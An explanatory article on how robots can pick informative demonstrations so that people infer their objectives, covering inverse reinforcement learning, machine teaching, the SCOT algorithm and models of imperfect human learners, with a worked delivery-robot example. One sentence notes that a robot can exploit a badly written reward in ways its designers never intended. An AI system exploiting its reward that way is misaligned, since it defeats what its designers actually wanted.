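# Choosing examples of robot behavior that show people what the robot is trying to achieve

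## Why does it matter which examples a robot shows?

Communicating a robot's objective means helping people understand what the robot is trying to achieve well enough to predict how it will act. The objective is a rule that scores behavior, and the robot picks the behavior that scores highest. Engineers write some of these rules by hand and have robots learn others from data. Either way, the people who ride in the robot or work next to it see only its behavior, and some behaviors are far better evidence of the objective than others.

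Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) point out in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* that a self-driving car on an empty highway drives at the speed limit and stays in its lane, whatever trade-off it makes between getting there quickly and keeping clear of other cars. A passenger could watch for an hour without finding out whether the car is cautious or aggressive. If it has to merge into a lane with another car in it, a passenger can tell within a few seconds, because an aggressive car speeds up and cuts in front while a cautious one brakes and merges behind.

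Passengers can learn how a car behaves by riding in it. Huang (2019), in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, calls this passive familiarization and objects that it might take hours or even days, because it depends on which situations happen to come up. In the meantime, a safety driver may misjudge the car, trusting it in a situation it cannot handle or grabbing the wheel in fright when it does something unexpected but safe. Engineers can list what a robot will do in every situation it will meet in a factory, but not in city traffic or a crowded hotel lobby. In those settings, they can instead choose a few informative examples and show people those first.

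### A delivery robot and a muddy cell

The terms used here come from the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists use this model to infer preferences. A *state* describes the situation at one moment. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, and it leads to a new state, perhaps with some randomness. A *policy* is the rule that gives the robot's action in every state. The *reward function*, the technical name for the objective, assigns a number to each action in each state. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, often with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from one run, and it is called a *demonstration*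 when the robot shows it to someone who is meant to learn from it.

Huang and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum. *Features* are measured aspects of behavior, such as the distance to the nearest car, and *weights* are the numbers that say how much each feature counts:

R(trajectory) = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

The form is less restrictive than it looks, because nothing limits how complicated a feature may be.

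Suppose a delivery robot crosses a floor of square cells to reach a door. Each step reduces its reward by 1, and each muddy cell it crosses reduces it by 3 more. Somebody watching knows the layout and the penalty for a step, but not the penalty for mud. Here is what the robot does on three floors, each with the door five cells away.

| Floor | Straight route | Way around | Robot's choice | What the watcher can conclude |
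|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, no mud | 5 steps, total −5 | none needed | straight | nothing about mud |
| One muddy cell, short detour | 5 steps and mud, total −8 | 7 steps, total −7 | around | mud costs at least 2 |
| One muddy cell, long detour | 5 steps and mud, total −8 | 9 steps, total −9 | through the mud | mud costs at most 4 |

If x is the unknown cost of mud, the straight route over the muddy cell costs 5 + x. The robot chose a route costing 7 instead, so x must be at least 2. On the third floor it chose the route costing 5 + x over one costing 9, so x can be at most 4. From these two runs, the watcher can infer that the cost of mud is between 2 and 4, while a hundred runs across the open floor would tell her nothing about it. Each bound comes from a *counterfactual*, a route that the robot could have taken but did not. The watcher learns very little from a demonstration unless there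 is a counterfactual that the robot might plausibly have chosen.

### Why many rewards fit the same behavior

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward from behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds good behavior by trial and error. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the reverse problem of extracting the reward from behavior that is already optimal. Most of the interest has come from people who want machines to learn from humans. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that rewards are hard to write by hand. A robot can exploit a badly written reward in ways its designers never wanted, so demonstrating a task is often easier than putting it into a formula. IRL also differs from imitation learning, which copies actions without inferring a reward. The largest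 published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers used 110 million trips to estimate what travelers care about in a route, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

Ng and Russell identified the central difficulty: many different rewards usually make the same behavior optimal. Some of these rewards are trivial. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of a reward that is zero everywhere, which fits any behavior because it makes every policy optimal. Others differ only in scale. A robot with a penalty of 10 per step and 30 for mud moves just as the delivery robot does, so the watcher above had to know the penalty for a step before she could put a number on mud. Otherwise she would learn only that mud is between two and four times as bad as a step.

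Rewards that look quite different can also produce the same routes. For example, the delivery robot's reward of −1 per step could be changed by adding 1 for every step that brings it nearer the door, counting rows plus columns, and subtracting 1 for every step that takes it further away. A step toward the door then has a reward of 0, and a step away has a reward of −2. The robot's preferences among the routes don't change, because the additions and subtractions total 5 on each one. The straight route has five steps nearer, the seven-step detour has six nearer and one away, and the nine-step detour has seven nearer and two away. The general method is to give each state a number, called a potential, and add the change in that number to the reward as the robot moves. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that, for one fixed environment and a standard model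 of slightly random choice, changes of this kind are the only ambiguity left to an observer who knows the agent's complete policy.

Changes of scale and potential don't matter to a passenger, since they alter nothing the robot does. But she has seen only a few runs, not the complete policy, and a mud cost of 2.1 fits the two informative runs as well as 3.9 does, although the two values lead to different behavior on other floors. Seeing runs in varied environments helps. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) start from the known result that even perfect information about optimal behavior in one environment does not identify the reward, and prove that demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. Their proof covers agents whose choices contain a measured amount of randomness, so it does not carry over directly to a robot that always takes the best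 route. The mud example is similar, though, in that it took two floors with different detours to get both an upper and a lower bound on the mud cost.

### How people read purposes from movement

All of this assumes a watcher who reasons from behavior to purpose. Psychologists have good evidence that people do so, at least in simple settings. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that an observer has a rough model of how a sensible agent plans and runs it backwards, asking which goal would have made these moves a reasonable plan. They formalized the idea with Bayes' rule:

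P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The first factor on the right is large when the actions are an efficient way to reach the goal. The second is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. In the model, the agent chooses good actions more often than bad ones, but not always the best ones, so an inefficient step lowers the probability of a goal without ruling it out.

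In the first of three experiments, 16 people watched a dot move through a grid maze with three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was whenever the animation paused. The best version of the model correlated at 0.97 with their average ratings, but a crude rule that looks only at the dot's latest move reached 0.96, so the correlation alone does little to favor the model. Cases where the model and the rule differ are more informative. When the dot went around a solid wall, people thought goals A and B were about equally likely. When the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B and the dot took the same path around it, they rated B less likely. Their conclusion changed because of a route the dot didn't take. Someone watching a robot needs the same kind of reasoning to put limits on how strongly the robot's objective penalizes mud.

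A second experiment asked another 16 people to judge the dot's earlier goals in hindsight, and the model again did better than the crude rule, at 0.95 against 0.91. The third experiment comes closest to what a robot's passenger has to do. In it, 23 people saw complete paths to a single marked goal and then judged which of two paths the same agent would take from a new starting point. If earlier runs had detoured through the same spot, people expected the agent to visit that spot again, and they were more confident when the detours were longer or there were more runs. A model that allowed for an intermediate goal had a correlation of 0.96 with their predictions, compared with −0.03 for a model that allowed only one fixed goal.

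The experiments tested small groups from one university's subject pool on very plain mazes, and different versions of the model performed best in different experiments. The instructions also told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, so they didn't have to decide whether the dots had a purpose. People may or may not assume that a robot has one.

A goal is only the place the robot is trying to reach, while a reward also covers what it will put up with on the way, which is what the delivery robot's passenger wants to know. In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) argue that people make this kind of inference too, assuming from early childhood that others weigh the rewards of an outcome against the costs of getting it. In one of their studies, five-year-olds watched a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, and cookies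 over crackers when the cookies were closer. The children said the puppet preferred crackers, its choice when distance played no part, even though it had chosen each snack once. In another study, one puppet preferred crackers and a second liked both snacks equally. The crackers sat on a high box and the cookies on a low one, and both puppets took cookies. Asked which puppet could not climb, children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried. They inferred a cost from a preference and a choice, much as someone watching the robot infers the cost of mud from the length of a detour.

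A paper from the same research group, *The naïve utility calculus: Joint inferences about the costs and rewards of actions*, tested similar numerical judgments about agents moving through more complicated scenes. It found that a model with both costs and rewards fitted people's answers better than models that inferred only a goal. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues say that their theory describes how people explain action, and that real people often fail to maximize anything. This caveat matters somewhat less for robots, because a machine that computes the highest-scoring route is closer to the intuitive theory than any human is.

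### The robot as teacher

In IRL, a machine normally watches a person to infer their reward. Huang and colleagues swap the roles, so that the robot knows its reward and the person infers it. In their setup, the person begins with some spread of belief over possible weights and updates it after each demonstration. A program then searches for the environments in which the robot's ordinary, optimal behavior would move the most belief onto the true weights. The program chooses only the environments and does not change how the robot drives. This is *machine teaching*, also called algorithmic teaching, which means choosing examples that lead a given learner to a known target. It requires a *learner model*, an assumption about how the learner turns examples into beliefs, and Huang and colleagues tested several such models on people in a driving study. They also assume that the person already knows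 which features matter. Someone who had never considered that mud might affect a robot's reward would not know what to infer from the seven-step detour.

A robot could display its weights instead of examples, but this works poorly for all but the simplest rewards. It would nearly work for the delivery robot, which has only two weights and easy arithmetic. But the route preferences that Google Maps learned have 360 million parameters, and reading them would not help a traveler. Even a short list leaves the reader to do the planning. A passenger who knows a car's weights on efficiency and distance to other cars still has to work out the best trajectory under both before she can tell whether the car will brake at this junction. The weights can also mislead. The delivery robot with its original penalties takes the same routes as the one with no penalty for walking toward the door, but anyone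 comparing the two lists would expect the robots to behave differently.

Huang and colleagues therefore want people to grasp the robot's trade-offs implicitly, well enough to anticipate what it will do. People don't need to write down the reward or even score a given behavior correctly. The idea that such predictions should extend to new situations is old in this line of work. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, had already used inferred goals to predict what an agent would do when its surroundings changed. To measure how well chosen examples work, researchers now usually show people the demonstrations, then present new situations and count how often people correctly identify what the robot will do.

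The count depends on which situations are in the test. Suppose two people have seen both mud demonstrations, and one now thinks the robot's penalty for crossing a muddy cell equals 3 extra steps, while the other thinks it equals 2.5. Both estimates fit what they have seen. If the straight route has one muddy cell and the way around adds six steps, both people correctly predict that the robot will go through the mud. If the straight route has three muddy cells in a row and the way around adds eight steps, the robot goes around, because the penalty for the mud equals 9 extra steps. The first person predicts this correctly, but the second puts the penalty at 7.5 and wrongly expects the robot to go straight.

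## How few examples would teach the objective to a perfect learner?

Two runs were enough to put the delivery robot's penalty for mud between 2 and 4, but whether that is a good result depends on who is watching. The theory starts with a perfect learner, who draws every conclusion the demonstrations support, remembers them all, and rules out no objective that fits the demonstrations. Although no passenger reasons like this, the number of examples such a learner needs measures how hard the objective itself is to convey, apart from lapses of attention or memory.

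Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the teacher's task as an optimization:

minimize cost(D), subject to loss(w\*, ŵ) ≤ ε, where ŵ = IRL(D)

Here D is the set of demonstrations, and its cost is usually just their number. The robot's true weights are w\*, and ŵ are the weights that the learner infers from D. The loss is the robot's total reward minus the total for the behavior that would be best under ŵ, with both scored using w\*. When ε is zero, the learner has to end up with behavior as good as the robot's. She doesn't have to recover w\* itself, which would be impossible because many rewards fit the same behavior. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025), which uses machine teaching to coach human teachers, reverses the problem by minimizing the learner's error subject to a limit on the teacher's effort.

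The *teaching dimension* is the smallest number of examples that singles out the target for the learner. For a family of possible targets, it is the number needed to teach the hardest one. The idea comes from work on classification, where examples are separate items with labels. *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments* (Walsh and Goschin, 2012) extended it to noisy settings and to Markov decision processes, where one example is a whole sequence of states.

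### What one action rules out

When the robot takes action a in state s, the perfect learner concludes that no other action b would have led to a higher total. Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the total is the weights multiplied by the feature totals that the robot can expect from there on. Write μ(s,a) for the list of those feature totals after action a. The learner's conclusion is then

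w · (μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0

and the only unknown in it is w. Each such inequality divides the space of possible weights with a flat boundary and keeps one side, called a half-space. On the delivery robot's first muddy floor, the way around takes 2 steps more than the straight route and crosses one muddy cell fewer, so the constraint is 2 × w(step) − w(mud) ≥ 0. With a step at −1 and mud at −x, this is the familiar bound x ≥ 2.

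Ng and Russell proved that a policy is optimal for exactly those weights that satisfy this inequality for every state and every alternative action. Brown and Niekum call this set of weights the *behavioral equivalence class* of the policy. A set of demonstrations also has a class, which contains the weights that satisfy the inequalities from the actions shown. This class is usually larger, because the robot has shown only some of its actions. Teaching is complete when the two classes are the same.

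Their example is a world of six cells in two rows of three. The goal is the top left cell, the cell beside it is grey, and the others are white. From the top right corner, the robot could reach the goal through the grey cell, but it detours along the bottom row. Two constraints capture the whole policy: white cells have no positive reward, and the grey cell is at least 2.539 times as bad as a white one. (The detour crosses three white cells instead of the grey one, so the factor would be 3 if later rewards counted in full, but they count 10 percent less with each step.) A single run from the top right corner establishes both constraints and so teaches the entire policy. Another run, from a start where the grey cell is not a shortcut, shows only that grey is no better than white.

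A perfect learner would need to see more than one run to learn the delivery robot's objective. Suppose the robot works on four floors, each with one muddy cell on a straight route of five steps, and going around the mud adds 2, 4, 6 or 8 steps, depending on the floor. Later its owner adds two floors with three muddy cells in a row.

| Muddy cells | Extra steps around | Robot's choice | Conclusion about the cost of mud, x |
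|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | around | x ≥ 2 |
| 1 | 4 | through | x ≤ 4 |
| 1 | 6 | through | x ≤ 6 |
| 1 | 8 | through | x ≤ 8 |
| 3 | 8 | around | x ≥ 2.67 |
| 3 | 10 | through | x ≤ 3.33 |

The runs with detours of 2 and 4 steps are enough to teach the robot's behavior on all four original floors. They show that x ≥ 2 and x ≤ 4, and the bounds of 6 and 8 follow from x ≤ 4. A robot with a mud cost of 1 would need only one run. It goes straight everywhere, and its run on the floor with the shortest detour shows that x ≤ 2, which implies all the other bounds. No mud cost needs more than two runs, so the teaching dimension of this family of objectives is 2.

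The original two runs don't determine the robot's route on either of the two new floors. Runs on the new floors show that the cost is between 2.67 and 3.33, which implies all the earlier bounds, so two runs are still enough, though not the original two. A teaching set is therefore minimal only for a given list of situations, and whoever picks the examples has to decide first where the learner's predictions must be correct.

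*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a single environment leaves the reward undetermined, more feedback there doesn't always help. The proof uses the differences in feature totals between any two runs possible in that environment. If a second environment allows a difference that no combination of these can reproduce, some wrong reward fits everything the learner could see in the first environment but fails in the second. Suppose the delivery robot also has a weight for carpet, but its building has no carpet. A million runs there would reveal nothing about that weight, which may determine the robot's route in the building next door.

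### Shrinking the space of rewards

The constraints that bind are easy to see with six floors and one unknown, but nobody can pick them out by eye with hundreds of states and eight features. Trying every set of demonstrations is also impractical, because the number of sets doubles with each candidate. Cakmak and Lopes (2012) proposed a shortcut in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*. Their algorithm draws many random weight vectors from a box and uses the share that satisfies all the constraints so far to estimate the volume of the rewards that remain possible. It then adds the demonstration that reduces this volume most, and repeats. Computer scientists call such a procedure *greedy* because it takes the best next step without looking further ahead.

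On a map where dark terrain carries a higher penalty than light terrain, the algorithm chose a single run, starting where a long light path was only slightly better than a short dark one. Near-ties like this give the tightest bounds, just as a watcher learns more about a mud penalty of 3 from a detour of 2 steps than from a detour of zero. Cakmak and Lopes estimate that, to do similarly well, a simulated learner needed about 16 times as many demonstrations from random starting points as chosen ones on two of their tasks, and about 8 times as many on two others.

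They also tested the principle on 80 people recruited online, who had to teach a simulated robot on the same maps. Of the 40 told only to pick informative paths, 5 found an optimal set. The other 40 got a hint that a path is more informative if the alternatives starting nearby are also good options, and 17 of them did. The hinted group still left the learner with far more uncertainty than the algorithm did, and its advantage over the other group was statistically significant on only one of the four tasks. Most people evidently don't think of near-ties on their own, but the hint helps some of them.

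Near-ties are ideal, but the volume measure fails on exact ties. On a floor with two muddy cells and a detour that adds six steps, both of the delivery robot's routes total −11. If the robot demonstrates each route once, the learner gets x ≥ 3 from one run and x ≤ 3 from the other, so she knows that x is exactly 3. That would settle the objective if mud were the only unknown. But if the penalty for carpet is also unknown, the remaining possible rewards form a line, with mud at 3 and carpet at any value. A line has no area, so the estimated volume is zero and the algorithm stops before the robot has crossed any carpet.

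Brown and Niekum, who pointed out this flaw, also describe two practical ones. The user has to choose a volume at which to stop, and no single threshold suits every problem. Estimating volumes from random samples fails when there are many features, because the remaining region can be so thin that no sample lands in it.

### Covering the constraints instead

Their own algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), never measures a volume. It lists the constraints that define the robot's behavior and looks for a few demonstrations that establish all of them:

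1. Compute the robot's best policy and the feature totals that follow each action in each state.
2. Write down the constraint for every state and every alternative action. Together these define the behavioral equivalence class.
3. Go through the constraints and delete any that the others already imply. A linear program, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints, can check this quickly.
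4. Run the policy from every possible starting state to get candidate demonstrations, and note which constraints each one establishes.
5. Pick the candidate that establishes the most constraints still missing, and repeat until none is missing.

On the robot's six floors, step 2 produces the six bounds in the table, step 3 leaves x ≥ 2.67 and x ≤ 3.33, and step 5 picks the two floors that establish them. Any reward strictly inside these bounds should then lead to the robot's behavior, but one exactly on a bound may not. For example, if the robot had worked on only the original four floors, a learner who settled on a mud cost of exactly 2 would think both routes equally good on the floor with the shortest detour.

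Brown and Niekum compared the two algorithms on 20 random nine-by-nine grid worlds with eight features. Each demonstration was one state and the robot's action in it. They then used Bayesian IRL to infer a reward from the selected pairs and counted the states in which the best policy under that reward took a wrong action.

| Method | State-action pairs | Wrong actions | Time to select |
|---|---|---|---|
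| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 31.4% | 568 s |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 s |
| Random pairs | 17.7 | 10.1% | none |
| SCOT without step 3 | 66.7 | 0.62% | 12.4 s |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.67% | 0.97 s |

SCOT took about a second, while the best volume run took almost three hours. Their accuracy is harder to compare because SCOT also used twice as many pairs. The volume method stops when it can't find another pair that reduces its estimate, and it stopped too early, so we can't tell from these figures how well it would have done with 17 pairs. Random selection is a fairer comparison. With about the same number of examples, it left the learner wrong in one state out of ten, compared with one in 150 for SCOT. Deleting redundant constraints also helped, because without that step SCOT picked almost four times as many pairs for practically the same accuracy.

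### Is the greedy set close to the smallest?

Brown and Niekum state that SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the minimum number of demonstrations, where 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. This can't be literally true, because no complete set is smaller than the smallest one. Reading it as "at most 1/0.63, or 1.58, times the minimum" doesn't work either. Suppose two demonstrations together cover 30 constraints, establishing 15 each. If another candidate establishes 16, eight from each half, the greedy rule picks it first. Each of the original two would then add only 7 new constraints, so the rule picks a candidate that adds 8, four from each half. If the pattern continues with candidates that add 4 and then 2, the rule picks four demonstrations where two would do. Larger versions of the example can make the ratio arbitrarily large, though it grows slowly.

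The 63 percent figure applies to a related problem, in which the audience will watch only k demonstrations. The first k greedy picks then establish at least 63 percent as many constraints as the best possible k would. This is the result that the one-line proof supports, and Cakmak and Lopes give the same kind of guarantee for how much uncertainty their own algorithm removes. When the demonstrations must establish every constraint, the classical bound on greedy selection is logarithmic. The greedy set is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m times as large as the smallest set, where m is the largest number of constraints that one demonstration establishes.

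In the grid-world test, this bound is fairly strong. With four actions, a single state-action pair establishes at most three constraints, so SCOT's sets were at most 1.83 times the minimum size. The smallest complete sets must have had at least 9.4 pairs on average, still more than the 8.5 at which the best volume run stopped. The bound is weaker for long trajectories that establish dozens of constraints at once.

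Brown and Niekum also use SCOT as a benchmark for learners who choose their own questions. On 100 random grid worlds, they compared several ways of choosing the state in which to ask for a demonstration. Asking where the learner risked the greatest loss came close to SCOT, while asking where the learner was least sure of the action ended up no better than asking at random. They call SCOT's result a lower bound on the number of questions, but it only approximates one because SCOT can exceed the minimum.

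Larian and colleagues extended SCOT to cases where the teacher has many environments to choose from. Their version makes two greedy passes, first picking the environments that can supply the most missing constraints, then picking the feedback within them. They tested it on two sets of 50 small simulated worlds, one of grid worlds and one where an agent had to reach a goal without touching lava. They held back 10 worlds in each set to see whether the learned reward would transfer. The rewards it taught led to no loss of performance in the held-out grid worlds and almost none in the lava worlds, whereas random teaching with the same number of queries led to clear losses. When the feedback consisted of demonstrations, the method needed only about four or five of the worlds. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, and both the teacher and the learner were programs that made no errors.

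They also compared demonstrations with pairwise comparisons, in which the learner is told that one run is better than another. With five queries, demonstrations narrowed the set of possible rewards the most, because the learner can infer that each action shown is better than several alternatives. With unlimited queries, comparisons narrow it further because they also rank the bad runs, while a demonstration of the best route doesn't show which of two poor routes is worse. That ranking hardly matters for predicting the robot in the same environment, since any reward consistent with all the demonstrations already makes the robot's routes optimal there. It could matter in another building, where the best available route may resemble one of the poor routes in the first.

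### A learner who looks at other features

All of these algorithms assume that the learner sees the same features of the world as the robot. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) shows how badly the learner can do when she doesn't. In its example, an agent moves along a row of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The best policy is to go to the right-hand end and then alternate between the two best cells. But the learner can only tell whether the agent is in the middle cell, so she can't distinguish this from going to the left-hand end, which is the worst policy, and she may well do that instead. A teacher who goes to the middle and alternates between the cells worth 0 and 0.5 gives a worse demonstration but runs a smaller risk, because the learner can only confuse it with alternating between the cells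 worth 0 and −0.5.

Haug and colleagues measure the danger by the *teaching risk*. When the vector of true weights is scaled to length 1, the teaching risk is the length of the part that lies in directions the learner cannot see. It is 0 if she sees everything that matters and 1 if she sees none of it. The delivery robot's weights are −1 for a step and −3 for mud, which form a vector of length √10. A learner who counts steps but doesn't notice mud has a teaching risk of 3/√10, or about 0.95. If she notices mud but doesn't count steps, it is 1/√10, or about 0.32. A teacher with time to point out only one of the two should therefore point out the mud.

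They prove that if the learner matches the robot's behavior perfectly in the features she sees, her shortfall in true reward is at most the teaching risk times the largest possible difference in feature totals between two policies. They therefore propose teaching features before demonstrating, which means telling a person that some quantity matters or, for example, adding a sensor to a machine. In each round, their algorithm teaches the feature that lowers the risk most. In simulated grid worlds, this worked much better than teaching random features. It did almost as well as simulating the learner's progress for every possible feature, which takes far longer and requires knowing how the learner learns. The bound was pessimistic, since learners with a high teaching risk often did well anyway. A harder problem in practice is that the teacher must know which features the learner already sees,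 and a robot cannot directly check this for a passenger.

### Teaching that adapts to the learner

SCOT picks its whole set in advance, which makes sense for a perfect learner because the teacher can work out what the learner will believe at every point. Real learners start with some knowledge and change their minds gradually. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learning program that adjusts its weights a little after each demonstration. Their first teacher is omniscient, meaning that it has the learner's current weights and update rule, and it picks the demonstration that will bring the weights closest to the target. They prove that the number of demonstrations needed then grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, so making ε ten times smaller adds only a fixed number of demonstrations.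 Among other conditions, the result requires that the robot have demonstrations available that push the weights in nearly the right direction, and that some setting of the learner's weights reproduce the robot's behavior almost exactly.

Nobody knows a human passenger's update rule, so the second teacher works without it. It uses a few tests to estimate how the learner currently behaves, then demonstrates the situation in which that behavior differs most in reward from the robot's. The researchers tried both teachers in a simple driving simulator with eight types of road. The learner had already practiced avoiding cars and stones, but still had to learn to avoid grass, pedestrians and the carpool lane. The second teacher concentrated on roads with these new hazards. Its learner improved much faster than one who saw random demonstrations, and nearly as fast as the omniscient teacher's.

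Kamalaruban and colleagues changed the reward so that driving in the reserved lane was rewarded unless police were present, in which case it was penalized. A learner that modeled the reward as a weighted sum of their features couldn't represent this exception, so it could never learn the correct reward for this road. The teacher kept finding the learner's largest error there and demonstrating the same road, and the learner did worse overall than one taught with random demonstrations. When the learner could represent the exception, the teacher was again much faster than random choice. A robot that adapts to a person's mistakes could get stuck in the same way if the person has no concept for the feature behind those mistakes. The robot would have to notice that repetition isn't helping and explain the feature.

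### What the perfect learner has to know

The learner in this theory needs few examples because she already knows so much. To get x ≥ 2 from a seven-step route, she must know the floor plan, including the route the robot didn't take. She must also know that only steps and muddy cells count, that the reward adds them up, and how much less, if at all, later rewards count. She also has to trust that the robot never makes a mistake. If a steering fault once sent it around the mud, she would rule out every value of x below 2, and if the true value was among them, no later run could restore it. She also doesn't use the fact that somebody picked the examples to teach her, although Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, found that people act differently when they are teaching a task than when they are just doing it.

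The learner also has to plan. For each reward she considers, she must work out the best that the robot could have done after every action it passed up, which is the same computation that the robot needs to choose its own route. SCOT takes a shortcut by calculating what follows an action from the robot's actual policy, which the teacher knows but the learner doesn't. Suppose she sees only the robot's first step, to the left of a muddy corridor. On the left there are two ways to the door, a bare route that takes seven steps and a carpeted one that takes five, while the corridor takes five steps and crosses one muddy cell. The robot is avoiding carpet and heading for the bare route, so SCOT counts it as established that the penalty for mud, x, is at least 2. But if the learner doesn't know the penalty for carpet, she could think that perhaps the penalty is 1 for mud and even less for carpet,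 and that the robot is heading for the carpeted route. She can rule that out once she has watched the whole run.

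## What changes when the learner is a person who infers imperfectly?

A perfect learner rules out every objective for which the robot's trajectory is even slightly worse than the best one. People can't be this strict because, as Huang and colleagues point out, someone watching a car doesn't know its exact state at every moment and can't reliably tell the best trajectory for an objective from one that is very slightly worse. For their driving study, they therefore modeled a learner who still infers the objective from behavior but is less strict about which objectives the behavior rules out.

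She updates her belief about the weights by Bayes' rule:

P(w | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(ξ₁ | w) × … × P(ξₙ | w)

Here w is a candidate set of weights, ξ₁ to ξₙ are the demonstrated trajectories, and P(w) is her belief in w before she sees them. The *likelihood*, P(ξ | w), is how probable she would find trajectory ξ if the robot's weights were w. The likelihoods multiply because, if she assumes the weights are w, seeing one trajectory doesn't change what she expects in another environment. The learner models differ only in the likelihood.

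The perfect learner uses *exact inference*, in which a trajectory has likelihood 1 if it is optimal under w and 0 otherwise. If she starts with equal probabilities, she ends up dividing her belief equally among the candidates under which every demonstration is optimal.

### Five forgiving learners

Huang and colleagues varied how the learner treats a candidate that fits badly. She may eliminate it, but only if the misfit exceeds a tolerance τ. Or she may re-weight it, so that it loses probability without ever reaching zero. If d is the distance between the trajectory the robot took and the one that would be best under w, the likelihoods are:

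- elimination: 1 if d ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise
- re-weighting: e^(−λd)

A large τ or a small λ makes the learner more forgiving. They also varied how she measures the distance.

| Distance | How far apart two trajectories are | What the person finds hard |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | the difference in total reward under the candidate weights | comparing totals |
| Euclidean | the average gap in position, moment by moment | telling similar movements apart |
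| Strategy | zero if both follow the same strategy, otherwise infinite | noticing differences within a strategy |

A strategy is a type of trajectory, such as merging behind the other car, whether closely or with plenty of room. Two treatments and three distances give only five distinct learners, because both treatments produce the same result with the strategy distance. An infinite distance eliminates the candidate under either treatment. Exact inference is elimination with the reward distance and a τ of zero.

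The re-weighting learner with the reward distance resembles *maximum-entropy IRL*, a method for machines that learn from people. It allows for demonstrators who make mistakes, by letting the probability of a trajectory rise exponentially with its total reward. Huang and colleagues have a faultless robot and an imprecise watcher instead, but they arrive at nearly the same formula:

e^(−λd) = e^(λR(ξ)) ÷ e^(λR(best))

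R(ξ) is the trajectory's total reward and R(best) is the highest total possible, both under w. The divisor is the same for every trajectory in an environment, so it cancels if we then divide by the sum over all the trajectories the robot could have taken. Huang and colleagues left out this second division after noticing that it hardly changed their results, so the match with maximum-entropy IRL is only approximate.

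### Three possible costs of mud

Suppose the delivery robot's watcher thinks the penalty for crossing a muddy cell is equally likely to be 1, 3 or 5. She sees the robot's two informative runs. In one, it takes a seven-step detour around the mud, and in the other, it goes straight through because the detour would take nine steps. For each candidate penalty, the gap in the table is the reward the robot would have given up in each run if that penalty were the true one.

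| Cost of mud | Gap in first run | Gap in second run | Exact inference | Re-weighting, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.21 |

If mud cost 1, the straight route in the first run would have cost 6, but the robot took one that cost 7. If mud cost 5, the robot's route in the second run would have cost 10, but going around would have cost 9. A learner who infers exactly therefore rules out 1 and 5, leaving only 3. The re-weighting learner instead multiplies the probabilities of 1 and 5 by e⁻¹, or about 0.37, and after normalizing she still gives them a combined probability of 42 percent. A learner who eliminates candidates with a reward tolerance of 1 keeps all three, because under either wrong cost the robot's route is only 1 worse than the alternative.

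The teacher could instead show the two runs on the floors with three muddy cells in a row, where the robot makes a detour of 8 extra steps but not one of 10. Exact inference again leaves 3 as the only possible cost of mud, so a teacher who assumes a perfect learner has no reason to prefer either pair of runs. The new pair is much better for the forgiving learners. If mud cost 1, the robot would have taken a detour costing 13 instead of going through the mud for 8, a gap of 5. If mud cost 5, the other run would also have a gap of 5. The re-weighting learner ends up 99 percent sure that mud costs 3, and the learner with a tolerance of 1 eliminates both wrong candidates.

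In all four runs, the robot's second-best route is only 1 worse than its best under its own objective. The runs differ in how bad its choice would look to someone with the wrong idea of that objective. A perfect learner can reject the wrong idea if the choice would be even slightly worse under it, but an imprecise learner needs the choice to be clearly worse.

In the same example, the division in maximum-entropy IRL lowers the probability of the true cost from 0.58 to 0.51 for the first pair of runs, if the two routes on each floor are the only options. Each wrong candidate predicts the wrong route on one floor but assigns a very high probability to the robot's choice on the other, which raises its probability under the full method.

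### Choosing examples without data on people

Huang and colleagues' program picks environments greedily and stops after ten examples, or earlier if no further example would raise the probability the learner assigns to the true weights. If the learner starts with equal probabilities and learns by elimination, that probability rises only when wrong candidates are eliminated, so the 63 percent guarantee for greedy selection applies.

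This guarantee doesn't ensure that the learner ends up believing the right thing. Suppose the best set of examples would eliminate all 999 wrong candidates out of 1,000. Greedy selection is guaranteed to eliminate only 632, which would leave the learner with 368 candidates and a probability of 0.3 percent for the true one. It usually does far better than that. For learners who re-weight, the paper offers no guarantee.

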